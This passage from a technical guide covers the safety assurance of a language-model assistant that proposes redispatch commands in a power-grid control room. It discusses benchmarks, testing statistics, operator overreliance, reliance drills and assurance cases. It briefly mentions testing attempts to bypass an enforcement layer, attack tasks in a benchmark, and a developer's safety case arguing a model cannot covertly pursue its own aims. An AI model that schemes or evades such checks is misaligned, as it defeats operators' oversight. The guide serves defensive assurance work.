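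A SIL would have to cover the complete function, from the measurement to the blocked command. A power-flow check depends on the state estimator, the network records and the solver, and an EMS normally has no SIL for any of them. Dividing the layer in two would be more practical. A small program on separate hardware, with its own measurements, could enforce a few fixed rules, such as refusing to raise the western station's output while the flow on line B exceeds 500 MW. Developers could build this part to SIL 2 and keep the full power-flow check as an extra safeguard, without claiming safety credit for it. Engineers call a simple, verified monitor around a complex controller a simplex architecture. Xia notes that this architecture assumes the monitor observes the grid's true state, so the small program's measurements and limits need as much care as its code.

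If an overloaded line B could injure someone, the safety function also has to include whatever relieves the line after a refusal. A trained operator can do this if there is enough time. Otherwise, the owner needs a conventional controller that can relieve the line without the language model. The model is then worth adding only if it finds cheaper or faster remedies than that controller.

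## Testing the model and calculating what the results prove

An enforcement layer can block a bad command, but the owner also needs to know how often the model will propose one, overlook a danger or misstate a limit. Published tests of language models on power-system work give a rough idea of these rates. Turning test results into a failure rate takes only a short calculation, but it also requires test cases that resemble the real work, which are harder to get.

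### Scores on power-sector questions

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation that works for utilities, has built a benchmark for the industry. According to EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), 94 experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover 35 areas of power engineering. Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs* gives the total as more than 2,100 questions.

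EPRI first gave the models multiple-choice questions to answer from memory, then repeated the questions with web search. It then turned some of the questions into open ones that needed a short written answer. It ran each model three times and reported the median. The scores below come from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025).

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search |
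|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Grok 4 matched the other models on multiple-choice questions but scored well below them on open questions. On the hardest open questions, the top models scored only 46% to 71%. Open questions are closer to control-room work, because operators don't get a short list of remedies that is sure to include the right one.

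EPRI counts a medium question twice and a hard one three times, so these scores are not success rates. A model that gets one easy and one medium question right but one hard question wrong has answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, but it scores (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 50%.

All four models in the table date from 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released better models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2), so the table understates what a utility can buy today. EPRI updates an online version as it evaluates new models (*EPRI's The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*). EPRI Journal's advice, which depends less on the exact scores, is to start with work in which errors are easy to detect and do little damage, and to have engineers review anything that affects safety, reliability or compliance.

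### Power flow without a solver

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out an optimal power flow without calling a solver. It used six small and medium-sized open models: Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 8B, a reasoning version of each, Qwen2.5 32B and its reasoning version, QwQ 32B. In each experiment, a model received 1,000 problems on a standard test grid of 14, 30 or 118 nodes. Software then checked whether each answer respected the voltage and generator limits and whether the power flows balanced at every node.

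The models failed almost completely, even though they passed 55% to 60% of the checks. They almost always stayed within the voltage and generator limits given in the prompt, but almost never satisfied the power-flow equations. On the 30-node grid, Qwen2.5 32B met every limit but passed only 0.134% of the power-flow checks. Those checks made up about 40% of the total, so a model could fail nearly all of them and still score about 60%.

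Training the models on solved examples improved the format of their answers and brought the numbers closer to the correct ones, but the flows still didn't balance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for satisfying more constraints, raised one model's power-flow score on the 30-node grid from 10.6% to 24.6%. With a line out of service, the same model scored 17.8%. A more detailed prompt made practically no difference. These scores overstate performance because the researchers excluded unreadable answers. On the 118-node grid, Llama 3.1 8B produced no readable answers.

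Bernier and colleagues point out that earlier work, including Bernier's own PowerGraph-LLM, judged models by their average numerical error and did not check whether the solutions were physically possible. This matters because a solution can have a small average error and still be physically impossible.

The six models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages do not apply to those newer models. Bernier and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that a test without tools partly measures arithmetic, and that a model could set up the problem and leave the calculation to a solver. The overload assistant works this way, so its owner needs to test whether it sets up the right problem and reads the result correctly, which this study did not cover.

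### A tuned model at Texas A&M

Utilities that want to keep their data in-house may prefer a small model trained further on power-system material. Slavchev, Keller and colleagues presented such a model in February 2026 in *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*. Working at Texas A&M University, they tuned Llama 3.2 3B on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o had generated from textbook pages, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing.

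The tuned model scored 0.77 on BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference answer. This is a poor measure of safety because "raise the western station by 120 MW" and "lower the western station by 120 MW" differ by only one word, but following one of them would overload line B. The test questions also came from the same textbook material as the training questions.

In a more practical trial, the tuned model and the original both read the output of a simulation of a synthetic Hawaiian grid. Both correctly reported 27.60 MW at one node and no voltage violations. The main difference was that the tuned model wrote more like a professional engineer, which helps a reader when the answer is right but makes a wrong answer more convincing. Slavchev and colleagues describe an early prototype, built on a model that is very small by current standards, and report no failure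 rate.

### Guessing

A gap in a model's knowledge does less harm if the model admits it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 open questions, each asked once (Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). They cover fields such as law, health, software and engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

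In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort. The firm revised the questions in October. On the new set, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67. If that is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model that knew only half the answers but guessed wrongly on 4% of the others would be wrong on 2% of all questions. It would be less useful, but an operator could rely more on the answers it gave.

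An owner needs both numbers, measured on questions about the owner's grid. In the overload example, the reply "I have no weather-adjusted limit for line B" would have been harmless, unlike the invented limit of 530 MW.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

If the overload assistant passes all n independent test cases, its failure probability p may still be well above zero, because it may have passed by luck. The chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, the chance of passing 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so passing 100 cases is weak evidence that p is below 1%. At the same p, the chance of passing 299 cases is just under 5%.

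By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. The table shows how many failure-free tests are needed to bring the limit below the upper edge of each on-demand SIL band.

| Failure probability below | Upper edge of | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
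|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To show that the probability of failure is below 0.01, the tester needs 299 tests with no failures or 473 with one. To allow for one failure, the tester must choose the 473-test plan before testing starts. The tester cannot correct a fault, drop the failed case and continue the count. A new prompt or a retrained model is a new version, and its count starts at zero.

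Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains when such figures are valid. Testers must detect every failure, including those that another failure hides. In the overload example, a tester who looked only at the flow on line B would count an answer that omitted the transformer warning as a success. The software must also start each test from the same known state, or behave as if it did. A language model's answer can depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so an assistant that keeps one conversation open for a whole shift does not meet this condition. To meet it, the owner can clear the conversation before each new problem, both in the tests and in service.

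The other test settings must also match those used in operation. When Mylonas and colleagues raised the temperature of their main model from 0 to 0.7, its rate of correct tool choice fell from 96.8% to 91.9%. A test at temperature 0 would therefore have overstated its performance at 0.7.

### What the Greek experiment's clean record proves

In the Greek digital-twin experiment, four models completed 1,416 runs without breaking any of the four procedural rules. If the runs were independent, the upper limit would be

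1 − 0.05^(1/1416) = 0.0021, or about 0.21%.

But the runs repeat only 118 tasks, and running the same request again through the same checking software adds little information. Counting each task once gives a limit of about 2.5%, and counting only the 87 distinct wordings gives 3.4%. Mylonas and colleagues warn that repetitions of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation, and they say their own limits describe only this benchmark.

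Some rules were also tested far less often than others. Only 180 of the 1,416 runs needed an operator's approval, and they came from 15 tasks. For the approval rule, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.7% if each run counts as a separate test and 18% if each task does. These limits do not mean that the approval step is likely to fail. Reviewing the layer's code and testing each branch would give much stronger evidence than more runs of the same tasks.

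The 0.21% figure falls within the SIL 2 band and the 2.5% figure within SIL 1, but neither qualifies the system for a SIL. Both figures concern the enforcement layer. The models themselves failed on 6% to 10% of runs, for example by simulating the wrong hour or using the wrong day's data. An owner who quoted 0.21% as the assistant's failure rate would understate it by a factor of about 30 or more.

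The tasks also poorly match a control room's needs. The researchers chose them to exercise every rule, so 14 of the 118 are attacks. A SIL also requires evidence that the developers controlled systematic failures, and tests cannot replace that evidence, however many run without a failure.

### Demand profiles and rare events

A failure rate applies only to a particular demand profile, the mix and frequency of situations that the component meets in service. Suppose the overload assistant fails in 0.1% of ordinary overloads and in 10% of overloads during storms, when several lines trip and some measurements are missing. If storms account for 5% of overloads, its overall failure rate is

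0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.6%.

In a stormy year, when they account for 40%, the same assistant's failure rate is 4.1%, almost seven times as high.

Even a small difference between test conditions and service conditions can matter. Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating history given to a customer would usually not include that combination. If it occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the software fails there despite its excellent record. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. An assistant could similarly depend on the format of an alarm message, and nobody would discover this until a supplier changed the format.

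Random sampling from past operation produces a realistic mix of cases but few rare events. If a situation makes up one in 1,000 demands, a random sample of 299 has a 74% chance of missing it. The tester should therefore use the hazard analysis to divide the demands into groups and test each group separately. Showing a failure probability below 1% in each of ten groups takes 2,990 tests without a failure. The owner should report the result for each group as well as the average, because a mistake in the rarest group could black out a city.

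### Simulators and shadow-mode trials

Most of the cases for rare groups have to come from a simulator. Engineers can start from a recorded grid state, then vary the load, remove lines, delay alarms and delete measurements. A power-flow program can check whether the assistant's proposal relieves the overload and leaves the grid able to survive the loss of another component. This makes thousands of tests feasible, but a person still has to judge whether the assistant's explanation is true and whether it leaves out anything important.

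The number of simulated cases can also be misleading. A thousand versions of one overload, each with the load changed by a megawatt, are closer to one test than to a thousand. Testers need cases that differ in ways that could affect the model's output, such as the order of the alarms, the wording of the request, the cause of the overload and the available remedies.

In a shadow-mode trial, the model receives live data but nobody acts on its output. Utilities already use this kind of parallel running for a new EMS. Unlike a simulator, the trial exposes the model to real data, real interruptions and a real mix of situations.

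A control room with 60 relevant overloads a year would need about six months to collect 29 cases and five years to collect 299, by which time the supplier would probably have replaced the model. The cases also may not be independent, because twenty overloads in one storm can share a cause that leads the model to make the same error each time.

Comparing the model's proposals with the operator's choices is also not enough to mark shadow-mode results, because several remedies may be acceptable and the operator may not have chosen the best one. Engineers should save the grid state at the time of each proposal and simulate both remedies. They should also count the times the model failed to flag a problem. A shadow trial cannot show how operators would respond to the advice, because they do not see it. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study this in a control-room simulation that compares work with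 and without their assistant. EPRI plans to measure accuracy, trust and operational effects in pilots where utilities use assistants in their daily work.

Shadow mode and simulation work best together. The live trial, along with older records, shows how common each group of situations is. The simulator supplies enough cases to set a limit for each group. Suppose the assistant passes 2,995 independent tests on ordinary overloads and 299 on storms, and storms make up 5% of demands. The combined limit is

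0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145,

or about 0.15%. The owner should recalculate it if the weather, the grid or the operators' use of the assistant changes.

### Test questions seen in training

A model may pass a test because its training data included the answers. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on power dispatch and published its complete test set for transparency. Other researchers can therefore check the work, but the training data of any later model may include the questions. Models may also have been trained on the standard grids of 14, 30 and 118 nodes, which appear throughout the research literature. Bernier and colleagues found larger numerical errors when they disconnected one line, which they take as a sign that the models rely mainly on memory.

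Testers can check for this problem by comparing scores on published and private questions. Artificial Analysis uses both kinds, and the average scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets, so publication seems to have given the models little advantage there. Testers can also write new questions. OpenAI (2026) was concerned that older software flaws might have affected its test of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so it built an extra test from flaws of the previous three months.

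A utility is well placed to test a model on cases it has not seen, because the utility's own grid and recent disturbances are unlikely to be in any training set. If it tests a hosted model, the contract should bar the supplier from training on the test cases. Staff can also make a test less reliable by adjusting the prompt to fix failed cases. Each adjustment makes the assistant better suited to that set of cases, so its score becomes a weaker guide to how it will perform on new ones. Staff should keep a separate set of cases that nobody uses until the final version is ready.

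### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument about the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system, such as a flight computer, whose probability of failing in ten hours must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years to see one fail.

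Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the faults that appear often are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the test records of one real program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no other knowledge and sees t₀ hours of faultless operation, the probability of another t faultless hours is

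t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 without a fault is therefore 50%, and the chance of a full year without one is about 10%. Much greater confidence than that requires other evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of such evidence and found that each adds less than people hope. One source is the developer's record. If n earlier products all met the target and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a supplier's first ten model versions met the target, there would thus be a one in twelve chance that the eleventh would not, assuming the versions are similar enough to compare.

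Another source of evidence is agreement between separately developed programs. In experiments, combining such programs made a system more reliable, but much less so than if they had failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two language models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. Models trained on much of the same text could both be wrong far more often.

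These limits matter most for closed-loop use. Showing with 95% confidence that a function in continuous use meets even the upper edge of SIL 1 takes about 300,000 hours without failure, or 34 years. For SIL 3, it takes about 3,400 years. Running many simulated copies shortens the time needed, but only if the simulation is realistic.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. An assistant that handles a few overloads a month partly fits this description. If each test takes the full 560 seconds calculated earlier, 29,956 tests take 194 days on one copy of the assistant and about two days on 100 copies. Checking the explanations and devising the tests are bigger obstacles than computing time. At five minutes per explanation, a person would need about 2,500 hours to check them all, and it is doubtful that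 anyone could devise 29,956 independent and realistic overloads for a single grid.

The owner may not need such a low figure. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether safety always depends on it. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, observes that an outlandish claim can often be made provable by making it more modest and finding the evidence it needs. A modest claim for the overload assistant would be that it gives an unacceptable proposal in fewer than one in 100 ordinary overloads. A utility could test that with 299 well-chosen cases, but would then have to show that the enforcement layer, the operator and the protection relays can handle the remaining failures.

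## Making operator approval an effective check

Most of the rules and designs described so far rely on a person to approve what the model proposes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Greek system ties each approval to one exact action. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations also holds that the operator should have the final say. The paper is guidance, not a standard, so an auditor cannot penalise a utility for departing from it.

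Operator approval is useful only if the operator would notice that a proposal is wrong. In the overload example, most operators would spot the reversed stations because they know that more generation in the west pushes more power through line B. But an operator who relied on the assistant's screen would miss the invented 530 MW limit, the omitted transformer risk and the out-of-date line rating.

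### Evidence from control rooms

The most relevant study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), tested GridOptions in a working grid control room. The transmission operator TenneT uses GridOptions to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. It is an optimisation program, not a language model. It shows several switching plans with the evidence for and against each, so the operator has to choose between plans instead of accepting or rejecting one.

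All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the test. They scored 90 out of 100 for completing tasks and 69 for trust. Three of them, two of whom the researchers had picked for their good results, also rated the tool's usability at 92 and the workload at zero. But as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test included no case in which the AI offered a poorer solution. The test therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would catch its mistakes. They might also check less carefully on a busier day.

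The study was part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project has since defined 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, including measures of workload and trust, for evaluating such tools.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* tested AI support in a simulated process-plant control room. The support improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but they could become less aware of the plant's condition as they came to depend on the AI's guidance.

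### How often people follow wrong advice

The figures from medicine are clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Operators could come to trust a control-room assistant in the same way if it works well for months before its first serious mistake.

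*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. The participants rated their concern about ten patients, some of whom were heading for an emergency. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate worsened it by more than 100%. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant patient data, but the notes had little influence compared with the prediction.

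Other experiments report a wide range of rates. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors misjudged 66% of teaching questions and members of the public misjudged 75.5%, although some would have been wrong without the AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted only people who had first answered correctly. Wrong advice made them switch in 32.3% of cases if they had used AI before and 40.2% if they had not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and reported rates of only 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples.

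Language models can improve decisions even when people trust them too much. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis. Some had changed their answers because they saw the model as an expert source. Such trust does harm when the model is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians relied on a language model's diagnosis even when it was mistaken.

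Trained operators may do better than most of these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of overreliance and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Evidence of overreliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. But the radiologists were also experts at a familiar task, so a utility cannot assume that expertise will keep its operators from overrelying on advice.

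### Time pressure, explanations and alarms

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure, although earlier studies disagree about this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. An assistant that requires one click to approve a command but a typed justification to reject it would therefore encourage operators to approve.

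In the overload example, the operator must reject a bad proposal by minute 10 to have time to find another remedy. If the assistant takes its full 560 seconds, only 40 seconds remain for checking. Stopping the assistant after five minutes would leave five minutes to check.

Explanations do not reliably help people find errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Fluent, confident wording may make this worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations do reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The assistant's screen should therefore show the line limit from the EMS and the solver's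 predicted flow beside the model's explanation. An operator could then see within seconds that 524 MW is above line B's limit of 500 MW.

*Trusting the Tool* also describes the simple countermeasure of asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's. The overload assistant could require the operator to enter which station should reduce its output before it displays its proposal. This takes a few seconds and would expose the reversed stations, but probably not the missing transformer warning.

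Alarms also draw operators' attention away from checking proposals. At the 1,000 alarms an hour that Kroposki mentions, about 33 arrive during a two-minute check. If many of the assistant's warnings are false, operators may start to ignore it even when it is right.

### Manual skill and operator certification

An operator who rarely solves an overload alone will gradually become worse at judging solutions proposed by others. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* that reduced human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limits of AI tools. NAES, a company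 that runs power plants, wants its operators to know how to check an AI system's output against other sensors and how to keep working without the system.

NERC's certification does not cover these skills well. Its four exams are for reliability coordinators, transmission operators, staff who balance generation and demand, and staff who combine balancing with transmission work. According to NERC, a working group surveys certified operators about their jobs and uses the results to decide what each exam covers. Each exam is a three-hour multiple-choice test on a computer, according to HSI's *NERC Certification Exam*. HSI's *How to Study for the NERC Certification Exam* lists six areas of knowledge and about 30 reliability tasks. Operators renew the certificate every three years through training that includes at least 30 hours on standards and 30 on simulations or emergencies.

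A multiple-choice exam lists the right answer among the options, so it does not test whether candidates would question a single plausible proposal while alarms are arriving. The exams are also based on the job survey, which reflects current practice, so they are unlikely to cover checking a language model's advice until many control rooms already depend on it. Until then, each utility has to teach its operators how its own assistant fails and which EMS display reveals each kind of failure, and it could use some of the simulation hours to do so.

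### Measuring the check

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) proposes putting deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether people catch them, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. The paper accepts such drills during normal work if someone can stop the drill before it does harm. In the most dangerous settings, such as nuclear command, it would allow drills only in a separate training environment. A grid control room should follow the stricter rule and use its training simulator, because an operator might carry out a false redispatch before anyone could intervene.

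A utility could run the measurement in six steps:

1. Collect wrong proposals that the model produced in earlier tests, in its own words, since errors that staff invent may be easier to spot. Use only those that passed the enforcement layer, because operators would not see the others in service.
2. Mix them with correct proposals. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with 35 clinicians, made a quarter of the recommendations wrong and told participants that the system could err, but not how often. A utility should use a smaller share, or its operators will become unusually suspicious.
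3. Vary the conditions. Include storms, missing measurements, phone calls and the last hours of a night shift.
4. Record whether the operator rejects each proposal, for what reason and after how long. In the overload example, a rejection after minute 10 counts as a miss.
5. Give the operators some similar problems without the assistant, to find out how well they do alone.
6. Explain the errors to the operators afterwards, and repeat the measurement when the model, the prompt or the screen changes.

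*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. This record shows how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. But people rely less on the AI when asked for a first decision, so the utility should ask for one only in separate sessions, unless operators will also make a first decision in service.

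The results must include the correct proposals that operators reject, because an operator who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate. If 94 of 100 proposals are correct, and operators reject 10% of those while catching about five of the six bad ones, they turn down about nine good proposals. Each unnecessary rejection takes up time during an overload. Hunter and colleagues warn that a drill can make people too distrustful, which is one reason for the explanation afterwards.

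### How many errors get through

Suppose that 6% of the proposals that reach operators are wrong and that operators catch 80% of the wrong ones. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still get approved is

0.06 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.012, or 1.2%.

This calculation assumes that operators catch the model's errors equally well wherever they occur. That is unlikely, because a confusing situation with missing data is hard for both the model and the operator. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a ship-steering experiment whose automation was designed to err more often on harder problems, because real automation plausibly does the same.

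In the table, the model is still wrong in 6% of all cases, but most of its errors occur in storms, when operators also check less well.

| Situation | Share of cases | Model is wrong | Operators catch | Wrong and approved, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overloads | 90% | 2% | 85% | 0.27% |
| Storms | 10% | 42% | 35% | 2.73% |
| All | 100% | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |

The approved errors rise from 1.2% to 3.0%. A drill would not reveal this increase if the utility spread its planted errors in proportion to the cases, with 90% in ordinary overloads and 10% in storms. The measured detection rate would be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 80%, but operators catch only half of the model's real errors because 70% of those errors occur in storms. If operators missed every error the model made, all 6% would get through and approval would add no protection. The utility should therefore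 plant errors in the situations where the model fails, or report a separate detection rate for each situation.

Small drills also give imprecise results. If operators catch 20 of 25 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 59% to 93%. Even without the storm effect, the share of proposals that are wrong but still approved could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.4%. If they catch 80 of 100, that range narrows to 0.8% to 1.8%. These ranges assume independent results, so 100 errors shown to four operators are weaker evidence than 100 errors spread over fifty operators.

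In the table, storms account for more than nine-tenths of the wrong approvals. If the assistant stopped preparing commands during storms, wrong approvals would fall to 0.27% of all cases, but operators would have to handle storms alone. The sessions without the assistant would show how often they choose a wrong remedy unaided. With the assistant, 27.3% of storm cases end in a wrong approval. If operators alone choose a wrong remedy in a smaller share of storm cases, and their errors are of similar severity, the utility should switch off the proposals when a storm begins.

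## Writing the assurance case and keeping it valid

Test results, an enforcement layer and operator drills each address part of the risk from the overload assistant. An assurance case combines them in one written argument that the assistant is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers often propose assurance cases where no standard fits, because the owner chooses the evidence and then has to defend the choice. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). UK regulation still requires them for nuclear energy, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

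### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "operators reject at least 70% of wrong proposals in time". The evidence for it might be a record of simulator sessions. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, here why operators who catch planted errors in a simulator would also catch real ones at work. A top claim about the whole system rests on several sub-claims, and authors usually draw this structure as a diagram.

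An assurance case can easily omit the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI models for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers can see the test results but not why those results should establish the claim.

A good case also records doubts about its claims and arguments. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) quotes a definition of an "assurance deficit" as "any knowledge gap that prohibits total or perfect confidence". A defeater is a more specific doubt, a reason why a particular claim may be false or an argument may fail. For example, operators in a simulator expect trouble and may check more carefully than they do at work. The case's author can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow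 the claim, or estimate the remaining risk and have a named person accept it.

### Available methods and their assumptions

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for assuring machine learning components. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. According to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), this work runs in parallel with the component's development and starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for a car's emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence produced by the process.

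AMLAS therefore suits an organisation that controls how its model is trained. A utility that trains a small model for one task could complete every stage. One that buys a general-purpose model can write requirements, test the model and control its deployment, but has little evidence for the data and learning stages.

SACE, a related method, covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes its eight stages, which are meant for systems that can make decisions without direct human control in complex but known settings. SACE fits a closed-loop assistant better than one whose commands need approval. The requirement for a known setting is also hard to meet on a grid, where the most dangerous combinations of failures may never have occurred.

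UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, lists what a safety case must cover and leaves the argument to the developer. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) includes it among the frameworks that require a safety case, and says that relying on standards alone is impossible for machine-learned components. Because UL 4600 assumes that no driver is supervising, it offers little help in judging whether an operator's approval is an effective check.

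AI companies have begun to write assurance cases for general-purpose models, usually about catastrophic harm. In its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because it lacks either the stealth or the situational awareness to do so. This is of little use to a utility, because a model that cannot scheme can still mistake one power station for another.

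Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most such cases justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. A utility that buys a model cannot influence its design, but it can apply the same principle to everything it builds around the model.

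An assurance case from the model's developer would help the utility. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases and the operating company makes claims about its own use. Without a developer's case that covers grid work, the utility should assume only what its own tests show about the model.

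Most published examples come from transport, and there is no well-known AMLAS, SACE or UL 4600 case for a language model in a grid control room. The closest parallel is in air traffic control, where *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an AI agent that recommends turns and changes of altitude but is not a language model. Researchers trained it in a digital twin of London's area control centre that draws on data from over 20 million flights, and it has passed a simulation-based assessment with people in the loop. In energy, DNV's *Digital trust key to scaling artificial intelligence safely in energy networks* uses a British gas-network programme to illustrate AI assurance, a service that DNV sells.

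### A compact case for the overload assistant

The top claim of a first draft might read: "Version 1 of the overload assistant, used within its operating limits, leads to a wrong approved command in fewer than one in 300 overloads." A command is wrong if it leaves a line above its limit after the deadline or leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of any one element. The operating limits are:

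- The assistant only prepares redispatch commands, and an operator approves each one on a separate EMS screen.
- Exactly one line is overloaded, and the operator has at least 20 minutes to approve a remedy.
- There is no storm, and no measurements are missing near the line.
- The assistant stops after five minutes, and the operator accepts or rejects its proposal by minute 10.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main recorded doubt |
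|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant works only within these limits | Tests of the software that switches it off, including a storm that begins during a request | The storm warning may come late |
| 2. Fewer than 1% of the proposals that reach operators are wrong | 299 independent simulated cases without a failure, in a mix taken from a shadow-mode trial | Simulated alarms may be tidier than real ones |
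| 3. The enforcement layer releases only commands that pass its checks, and hands over to the operator on time | Code review, tests of every branch, attempts to bypass the layer | A permitted command may use up reserves that the city needs later |
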